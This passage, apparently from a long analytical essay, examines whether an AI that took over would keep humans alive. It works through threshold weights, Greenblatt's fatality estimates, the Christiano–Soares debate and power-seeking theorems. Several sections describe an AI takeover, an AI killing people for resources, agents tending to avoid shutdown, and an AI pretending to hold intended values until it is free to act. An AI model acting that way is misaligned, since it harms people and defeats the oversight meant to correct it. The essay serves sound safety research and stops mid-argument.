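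Yudkowsky and Soares then grant, for the sake of argument, that only humans satisfy the AI's notion of symmetry. Cloned or redesigned humans would still score higher than the present population, so the AI would replace the people now alive. Farmers have similarly bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, to the point that some have breasts so large that they cannot walk.

Even if the objective somehow required the specific people alive today, it would not require them to live well or freely. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that sustaining all of humanity's bodies would take 800 gigawatts. Earth receives about two hundred thousand times that in sunlight. An AI whose objective required only their bodies could store them using few resources and use the rest for something else, much as factory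 farms confine hens because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. People who press for better treatment of hens do so out of concern for the hens, not to get more eggs.

An AI that sought knowledge might have more reason to preserve people, because they keep generating new information. In another page of the supplement, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in history could preserve human brains or keep a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. Musk hopes that an AI will want to watch humanity develop, and a record would not satisfy such an AI. But it might learn more from many small populations under controlled conditions than from one free civilisation, so its curiosity would do little to protect people's freedom even if it kept some of them alive.

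### Comparative advantage and the horses

People might also survive by working for an AI or trading with it. The usual argument for this is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. It implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

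| | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each country makes everything itself | 26 | 50 |
| Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs, and trade saves work for both countries.

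Freedonia gains one hour from the trade. Suppose it could instead save three hours by seizing Sylvania's land. It would then do better to take the land. The law of comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that trading is better than ignoring the other party, not that it's better than replacing them. As Yudkowsky points out, the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist.

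The economics writer Noah Smith makes the hopeful case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a certain amount of compute (processing power) can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by running an AI doctor, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If compute is scarce, it should go to engineering, and the human should see the patient despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI doctor.

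The example leaves out the doctor's upkeep. Suppose the food, land and energy that support the doctor for that hour could instead run an equal amount of additional compute. That compute would produce $2,000 of engineering, so anyone who cared only about output would lose $1,800 by keeping the doctor. Smith accepts the principle. People don't need compute, he writes, but they do need energy, and the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He thinks other bottlenecks in making chips may prevent this, and that governments would probably step in if those bottlenecks didn't.

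Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things. After motor vehicles arrived, feed became cheaper, but the city land that stables occupied and the labor of looking after horses had more profitable uses, so owners sent their horses to slaughter. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that horses have survived, but in far smaller numbers than before the car, and that people keep them largely for entertainment.

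Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that people are better placed against AI than horses were against engines. Engines beat horses by roughly the same factor at every job, whereas an AI might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists. Leaving some economics to people would then free AIs for software. He adds that people can use new technology, which horses could not, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

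One commenter replied that a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive. If an AI that outperforms the best humans at everything needs only 10 watts, the same energy could run ten of them. Another pointed out that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. Tabarrok's point about uneven abilities is correct, but it matters less once anyone can make more AIs for whichever job is short of workers. His point about ownership doesn't apply to an AI that pursues its own objective and is strong enough to take what it wants.

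### What economists expect to happen to wages

Recent economic models treat the relation between wages and upkeep more carefully. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for total output,

*Y* = *A L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, and an AI that can do everything a worker does counts as a worker.

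If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *k* while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of *k*⁻ᶜ. With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage. Better technology can offset this, perhaps for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which Barnett thinks physics is unlikely to allow.

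In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce. AIs that need less energy than people can keep labour plentiful, so wages can stay below subsistence. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity.

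The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), people's pay approaches a level no higher than the cost of the compute needed to replicate their work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units of compute and each unit costs $5, a bookkeeper can earn up to $50 an hour. In the model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before.

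Restrepo also explains why AIs would not leave essential work to people, contrary to a simple reading of Ricardo. If people kept some of the essential tasks, their output would stay fixed while the AIs' output expanded, and growth would stall. A growing AI economy therefore automates every task that would hold it back, and people keep at most the work that growth doesn't depend on. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". He cites estimates of at most 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all computers in the long run. At those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

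The two economists differ mainly over scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails if land or energy limits output, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He expects AGI to expand their supply. But if an AI's objective always gains from more resources, they are scarce by definition at its optimum, because every unit has another use. Restrepo's result may describe the coming decades well without showing where such an AI would end up. Both models also assume that people keep whatever they own, which depends on institutions rather than production.

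### Reasons to keep people for a while

An AI may depend on people for a long time before it comes close to its optimum. Schmidhuber said in 2024 that no robot could do what a twelve-year-old can do with a football. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to such physical work, which takes far more compute to replicate than reasoning does. If this work requires enough compute relative to what is available, people can keep essential physical jobs for a long time, or indefinitely if compute has an upper limit.

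Physics probably imposes a limit, so this argument could in principle extend to the optimum. But the human body shows that matter can do such work on about 100 watts. A system that could build bodies to its own design would have no obvious need for the existing ones, as in the symmetry example.

An AI may also need people to check results. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification, because AI labour without enough human oversight produces "counterfeit utility" that depletes the economy's capital. This gives companies and governments a good reason to keep people in charge of checking, but not an AI with its own objective, because that AI can judge results by its own standard even if people would call them counterfeit.

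Replacing people takes resources too. Suppose that building robots to take over human work would use 100 units of resources and then save 2 units a year, so that recovering the initial resources would take 50 years. An AI whose objective covers only the next ten years would keep the human workers, and its global optimum would include them for that period. An AI whose objective covers a million years would replace them. In Restrepo's model, the shift is gradual if compute is the constraint and abrupt if the constraint is a missing algorithm. In the second case, an AI could suddenly stop needing a particular group of workers.

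For an AI with a long horizon and enough capability, human labour, inspection and the resources needed to replace people affect how it reaches the optimum more than what the optimum is. A lasting goal of gaining information or variety could affect the optimum, but only if living humans supply something that no record, simulation or redesigned human could. An objective specific enough to require living humans is close to having people as its goal rather than as a means.

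## How much an AI would have to care to keep humans alive

An AI that cares even slightly about keeping people alive for their own sake can have a very different optimum from one that is indifferent to them. A short calculation shows how little the AI would have to care.

### The weight at which the optimum changes

Let an AI's objective be

*U* = *r* + *w*·*h*,

where *r* is the share of the Sun's light that the AI uses, *h* is 1 if humans live and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the weight the objective gives to their living. Suppose that the AI gives up only one thing by keeping people, the light that passes through a gap in its solar collectors. By Yudkowsky's geometry this is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If the AI closes the gap, it uses all the light and everyone dies, so it scores 1. If it leaves the gap, it scores 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + *w*. Leaving the gap is better whenever *w* is greater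 than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A weight *w* of one billionth is about twice what is needed to keep humans alive. An AI with that weight still has humans in its global optimum, even though it cares a billion times more about having all the sunlight than about all of humanity. If *w* is zero, the optimum has no humans, however little the last bit of sunlight adds.

As the weight rises, the optimum jumps from no survivors to full survival at the threshold and then stays the same. An AI with a weight of 0.5 leaves the same gap as an AI with a weight of one billionth, because *h* is already at its maximum of 1. More care of this kind makes people's survival more secure but gets them nothing beyond survival.

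### The cost of delay

An AI that kept humans alive would probably lose more from delay than from the gap. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers an AI that expands its industry as fast as possible, which might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart. To keep people alive, it would have to build shelters and move everyone into them first, or do more of its early building in space. Either would delay its expansion, and some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

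Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the delay and the resources used would together lose well under a billionth of everything AIs could eventually reach. Keeping Earth habitable would take longer than sheltering people, but he expects the loss would still be less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital emulations of their brains) might use about a trillionth.

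These are shares of a total much larger than the Sun's output. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion Sun-like stars each, or 10²⁰ stars, the light that falls on Earth would be about 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. A delay that loses a billionth of the total loses over 10²⁰ times as much as leaving Earth its sunlight. So if *r* now means the share of everything within reach, the delay sets the threshold, and humans stay in the optimum if *w* is greater than about a billionth.

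An AI would make nearly all of this sacrifice at the start. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds that the AI could give humans an entire star a few decades later for far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources.

### When a billionth is not enough

A month's delay matters much more to an impatient AI. If an AI values each year 10% less than the year before, the delay lowers its score by about 0.9%. It would keep people alive only if it gave them a weight above 0.009, about nine million times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that impatience also has a benefit, since an AI that cares little about the distant future gains less from taking over and has more reason to accept a deal.

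Rivalry raises the threshold in a similar way. If several AIs are racing to claim resources and can't agree to slow down together, one that stops to build shelters may lose a large part of its share to the others, even though its delay barely reduces what the AIs claim in total.

A third case is a fight with humans for control. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of taking over if it kills most people first and a 98% chance if it spares them. Sparing them lowers its expected share of resources by 0.01, so it will spare them only if *w* is above 0.01. An AI with a weight of one in a million would kill most people to take over, even though it would keep them alive if it were already in control.

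An AI might also want to keep humans alive but never act on that preference. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect humanity in this way.

### Christiano and Soares

Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* was about an AI that places exactly zero weight on human survival. In a comment on the post, Christiano asked whether zero is realistic. If an AI gains as little from killing people as he estimated, slight preferences decide whether it kills them, and he complained that Soares had said almost nothing about those preferences.

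Christiano had two reasons to expect an AI to care a little about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend much more than that on many things, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also thinks that preferences form in messy ways, so there are many ways a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could see the probability of such care going down to 50%, but not to 10%.

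He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause. He also thought weaker AIs might kill people during a takeover, or AIs might have other preferences that conflict with human survival. He considered all three likelier than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

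Soares had already answered part of this in his post. He thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as giving it all the goals its makers intend. In his reply to Christiano, he granted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an improved copy of humanity, which he counts as killing us. He compared this to people who want to preserve nature but then re-engineer it to end the suffering of wild animals. He also doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

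In the formula, Christiano's argument is about *w*, and it is strong because a billionth is a very low bar. Soares's reply is mostly about *h*. The formula assumed that *h* is 1 only when actual people go on living. If the AI's *h* is also 1 for stored brain scans, or for creatures that resemble people and are easier to please, then a higher *w* doesn't help us. The AI will choose whichever option scores best overall, and that is unlikely to be the present population.

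*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, a LessWrong post that lists the stages of this debate, notes that Christiano has also compared AI's likely niceness to the way people are somewhat nice to animals. In that exchange he argued that people care a little about what actual cows want. If they only enjoyed having cows around, redesigned cows might suit them better. Someone who tries to help another creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. An AI with even a trace of this attitude would notice that people don't want to be replaced.

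Soares doubted that this attitude is natural for a mind to have. There are many ways to care about the preferences of weaker beings, and most of them go wrong. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes literally and let them ruin themselves. He suspected that if humans met a young alien species, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. The exchange did make him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

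Both sides are reasoning from one example, since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. *Niceness is unnatural* supports Soares's side by arguing that the details of human kindness depend on how our minds happen to work. A very different mind would fill in those details differently, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If many unrelated accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will have had their own accidents, and some of those will probably have made them kinder too. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. This makes the systems a less random sample of possible minds than Soares's argument suggests, although a system can seem kind to its trainers without caring about anyone.

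### A share or an amount

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily spend a slight share of its resources on them. A person who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 doesn't fill 1% of the pantry with apples; they just eat peaches. Similarly, an AI that likes humans a little may like something else more and spend everything on that, including the last billionth of its resources, which would be a whole galaxy if it had a billion of them.

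To see what depends on this, let the AI's score count galaxies:

*U* = *G* + *W*·*h*,

where *G* is the number of galaxies it uses and *W* is what living humans are worth to it, measured in galaxies. If it can reach a billion galaxies and keeping people loses it a billionth of them, humans stay only if *W* is greater than 1. An AI that valued humanity as highly as a million stars would let everyone die, because a galaxy has a hundred billion. If it could reach ten billion galaxies, humanity would have to be worth ten. The same fixed amount of care becomes less adequate as the AI gets richer.

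This changes if the AI has diminishing returns. Suppose its score is ln *G* + *W*·*h*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Losing a billionth of its galaxies then lowers the first term by about a billionth, whether it has a thousand galaxies or a trillion, so a *W* of two billionths is always enough to keep humans alive.

Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight care he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, even when that is a large amount in absolute terms. He agreed that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not be willing to do this, since it has no reason to favour the beings who were using the matter first. But he wrote that people often have other kinds of motives, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy.

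Another commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect such insensitivity to scale in a superintelligence, and thought that a mind which generalised it would lose many of its abilities. That seems too strong, because a person can refuse to kill in exchange for a galaxy and still be good at arithmetic. Greenblatt's example works because most people refuse to kill whatever they are offered, without weighing the victims' lives against the offer. His case for survival therefore needs an AI with something like that refusal. A maximiser that adds up amounts, as in the first of these two formulas, would need to care about humanity a great deal to keep humans alive.

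### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile. People care about many things, and he thought that an AI that left out just one of them could make the future worthless, even if it got all the others right. His best-known example is boredom. An AI that valued everything people value except novelty might find the best possible moment and repeat it forever, all over the universe.

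Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that this shows only what happens when a component of value goes to zero. It is little evidence about the small errors one would expect from a system that has learned from a lot of data. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so one could call faces fragile too, but image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might. She suggests that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by someone trying to write down human values from memory. Writing values down this way may have seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

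Grace also argues that "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. People would disagree even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human. Anyone arguing for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI values will be too far from the region, and nobody has established what distance would be too far.

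The weight calculation supports her on one point, that human survival is much less fragile to errors in the weight than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. If the correct weight on human life is 1 and the AI ends up with 0.001, the error is 99.9%, yet the AI still keeps everyone alive when the loss from doing so is a billionth. People drop out of the optimum only if the error takes the weight almost to zero. But Yudkowsky's thesis is also about whether the future is worth having, and a universe that repeats one blissful moment might have billions of people in it.

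But the definition of *h* could be fragile even if the weight isn't. An AI that has learned a slightly wrong idea of what a living person is will look for whatever fits that idea with the fewest resources, and that may be something nobody would call a person. The comparison with faces doesn't cover this, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser searches for the highest-scoring thing that counts as a face. If a judge of faces had a small flaw, ordinary images might never reveal it, but a search for the image it rated highest could quickly find one that scored well because of the flaw.

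Grace also acknowledges the danger that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act. Its real values could then be almost anything, and the close resemblance of AI-generated faces to real ones would not be reassuring. She thinks that if developers avoid creating such a system, the remaining errors may well be very small.

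### Preferences against people

Christiano's point about slight preferences applies equally to a slight preference against human survival. If *w* is negative, the optimum has no humans even when killing them gains the AI nothing. An AI with a weight of minus one billionth would give up as much as a billionth of everything within its reach to ensure that no humans survived. If clearing a bunker of survivors took more resources than it yielded, an indifferent AI would leave them alone, but this AI would still clear it.

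A preference that could lead an AI to kill humans need not be anything like hatred. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that training might leave a personal assistant with motives such as making Earth beautiful, curing cancer or creating plenty of rewarding work for assistants. Pursuing any of these to the limit could kill everyone. The commenter asked why we should expect an AI to act on small motives that favour us but not on these.

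Greenblatt argues that an AI can keep people alive using few resources while it does something else that destroys Earth. For example, it could move them to shelters and then build its data centre. So people can survive an AI's strange plan for Earth if the AI also places a small positive weight on them. Only a further preference about people themselves would rule out their survival.

He thinks such preferences are possible because humans are prominent in training, and he guesses that they add an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction if AIs take over. He keeps the figures low partly because he expects an AI that reflected on its goals to settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. The same reasoning counts against some friendly preferences, since an attachment to this particular population is as specific as a dislike of it. An AI would therefore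 be more likely to keep us alive out of some general respect for existing beings. The calculation can't establish whether an AI is more likely to care for humans or dislike them, though measurements of language models' preferences may offer some evidence.

### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI that doesn't care about people might spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. The simplest case would be a trade with an alien civilisation that it met in space. Christiano and Greenblatt also take seriously *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. In Christiano's version, humans who survive elsewhere run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and reward the AIs that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a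 reason to be kind. If the expected reward is worth *p*, the AI spares humans when *w* + *p* is greater than what it would lose by keeping them, so a *p* of about a billionth would be enough.

Soares agrees that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but everyone would have to die first, and their rescue would depend on the aliens' compassion. He also argues that anyone able to pay would have endless other things to buy, such as giant gold obelisks, leaving little for one species. He says that whenever he has looked closely at one form of the acausal argument, it has seemed like mumbo-jumbo. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes added that buyers might want different things, and that an AI unsure of its customers would do best to keep people in storage so it could sell them to the widest range of bidders. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder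 wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. Nobody has any evidence about what such bidders would want or how much they would offer, so this is the weakest ground for expecting people to survive.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt has made several attempts to estimate probabilities from these considerations, conditional on a takeover by AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. Elsewhere in the thread he lowered the 50% to about a third, and an edit to the original comment gives 20% instead, along with a 40% chance that more than half of all people die.

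His 2025 notes break the estimate down by cause:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The takeover row applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll is around half of humanity.

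The first row comes mostly from the argument about small weights. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from care or trade, and a 20% chance that a small motive fails. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the estimate to account for AIs that care a lot (which he thinks is 30% likely) and AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

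He became less optimistic in the comments. He estimated a 35% chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons, and a 75% chance that trade would give them enough incentive, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is among minds. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35% and left the chance of extinction at about 25%, while noting that much depends on what counts as extinction. His definition of death includes uploading people against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection.

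Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact figures deserve less weight than what they show about which assumption matters most. A commenter on Redwood Research's version of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even a little care, from any source, at no more than 10–15%. Using 12.5% instead of 85% for this chance lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 10%.

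Most of that 10–15% was for trade with aliens, which the commenter thought would work only if enough aliens minded the loss of humans in particular, even with many happy beings living elsewhere. The commenter gave only about 1% to care that came from training, partly because a takeover is evidence about the AI's goals. If developers had made an AI care about people in a way that held up under a superintelligence's scrutiny, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Greenblatt thinks a small preference for respecting existing beings is reasonably likely to appear by default, even if developers do no more about safety than commercial interest requires. A takeover would then show that the AI didn't care enough to leave people in charge, which takes far more care than a billionth.

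## What it means that most objectives exclude humans

*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* makes a claim about "most" functions, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are almost never the most efficient way to get something else. But there are infinitely many possible objectives, so nobody can count the ones whose best outcome includes humans and divide by the total. "Most" has a meaning only after somebody decides how much weight each objective gets, and different weightings give very different answers.

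### How the weighting changes the answer

Suppose an AI can cover Earth with factories, computers, solar collectors or towns full of people. If its objective gives each outcome a random score, each is equally likely to score highest, so the highest-scoring outcome has no humans 75% of the time.

Another approach gives more weight to objectives that a short computer program can express, halving the weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose the shortest program that ranks factories highest has 3 bits, the programs for computers and solar collectors have 4 bits each, and the program for towns has 6 because it has to describe people. The weights are then 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/64, and the best outcome has no humans 94% of the time. In a programming language with a built-in word for "person", the program for towns might need only 2 bits, which would raise its weight to 1/4, as much as the other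 three together.

One could also weight each objective by how often training produces it.

| Weighting | Chance that the best outcome has no humans |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 75% |
| Short programs | 94% |
| Short programs, with a word for "person" | 50% |
| Training that leads to the goal of towns nine times in ten | 10% |

The program lengths and the "nine times in ten" are invented. For an actual AI, the relevant weight for each goal is how often training would lead to it, and nobody knows those frequencies. *Most Functions* relies on a weighting closer to the one that favors short programs, since its claim is about reasonably short functions that developers could use in practice.

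The result of assigning random scores also depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the list had four kinds of town instead of one, the chance of an optimum without humans would fall from 75% to 43%. Listing every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms to avoid this problem would produce objectives that no developer could write down and no network could store. Nearly all of them would have an optimum without humans, because hardly any arrangements contain a living person, but they could also give completely different scores to two worlds that differ by one atom.

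The formula *U* = *r* + *w*·*h*, where *w* is the weight an AI gives to human survival, shows the same dependence. If *w* is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, it is above the threshold of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ almost exactly half the time and practically never zero. If simpler formulas are treated as more probable, zero becomes likely, because the formula is shorter without the last term. Expecting an AI to be exactly indifferent to people therefore depends on an assumption about how probable each value of *w* is.

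### Shuffling the scores

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define "most" without assigning a probability to every objective. They take any one objective and count the ways of shuffling its scores among the outcomes.

A follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrates the method with Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Ignore the game's usual points and give the three outcomes the scores 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

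| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six orders, whichever three different scores are used. Whenever death has the highest score, swapping that score with the cherry's or the apple's makes going right the best move.

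Turner and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose that, after relabelling some states, the agent could do everything by going right that it could do by going left, and that it can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side. Then for any reward function, at least as many shuffles favour going right as favour going left.

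They define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, the average over many reward functions of the best it could achieve from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3. Going right therefore tends to both increase power and be the best move. But a move that gives more power isn't always best for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, such a move is best for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

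The result applies to shutdown because designers usually represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will tend to avoid that state if it could end up in thousands of others instead.

The theorem shows that more shuffles favour keeping options open, but it doesn't mention humans or show that they die. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

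Another of their examples suggests a reason for an AI to wait before killing anyone. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, since that would reduce its options. Killing everyone is just as irreversible, so an AI that wanted to keep its options open would have a reason to put it off, unless people were likely to close off more options than they provided, for instance by switching the AI off. This protection lasts only until the AI settles on a final outcome, when it will choose whichever one scores best.

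### Decision-makers that don't optimise

Real systems rarely find the best course of action, so Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent does. They consider any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* if, whenever it chooses from a smaller group of outcomes, swapping parts of the setting can make it choose from a larger group instead. If *n* such swaps always lead to different settings, at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger group as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man's case, *n* is 2.

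This covers some unambitious decision-makers. One reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting, picks one of the three outcomes at random and survives two times in three. A decision-maker that always chooses death is not retargetable. Since picking at random qualifies, a decision-maker can tend to "seek power", in the sense of the paper's title, without wanting power, simply because more of the outcomes involve survival than death.

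Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing such games, never learns to leave the first room under the rewards they consider, so changing the reward can't retarget it. A better explorer could be retargeted, because it would stay for the key in that room if keys were worth more than swords and leave to fetch a sword if swords were worth more.

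They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable agents will therefore tend to seek power in the real world. The first claim is plausible, because a method that can train a system for many different tasks is more useful than one that can't. The second also requires that changing the reward changes what the trained agent ends up pursuing, which the theorem doesn't establish.

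### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of what he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. On average, no world scores better than any other, high and low scores are equally likely, and how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes another. Her desires can also concern her own actions, so an agent that likes calculating pi might dislike stopping to turn people into raw material.

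Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, however different their consequences are. But if Gallow also assumes that her desires follow a bell curve, he finds that with three or more actions she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An action whose result is certain has the value of a single world, which could be very good or very bad for her. A gamble averages several worlds, so its value is usually closer to the middle and less often the best available. In his example, she chooses among three actions that leave different amounts to chance with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

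Sia also tends to keep her present desires in many simple cases, and to prefer actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she can commit to a plan for taking one of ten prizes, with a new one offered each day. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' result.

Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources. If Sia is novel and disruptive, protecting her own life may leave more to chance than ending it. He concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

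His own numbers are still hardly reassuring for anyone who thinks a superintelligence really would have random desires. He proves that when Sia chooses among *n* actions, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. If she had three actions available and one of them was to kill everyone, the chance that she would choose it would be at least 25%. This minimum depends on the number of actions, but it holds even if killing people isn't useful for most goals.

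### When more power is the likelier choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He also considers a maximiser with random goals, but assumes less about their distribution. He assumes that it favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of goals, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. The agent's goals concern only final outcomes.

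In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because it can then always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It may accept some risk to gain that ability.

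This gives Tarsney a qualified argument for survival. A dead agent gets whatever happens without it, and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Gallow's Sia might dislike being alive or seeking power, and Tarsney accepts that we can't be certain what an agent will do if it might have such dislikes. But if nobody knows an agent's basic preferences, he thinks it natural to suppose that the agent is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

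Real choices usually close off some lotteries while opening others, and then the ranking can fail. Tarsney extends it by allowing outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues do, but he proves that no ranking can cover every choice. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- The agent rules out one outcome and has a 1/3 chance of each of the others.
- The agent raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and has a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

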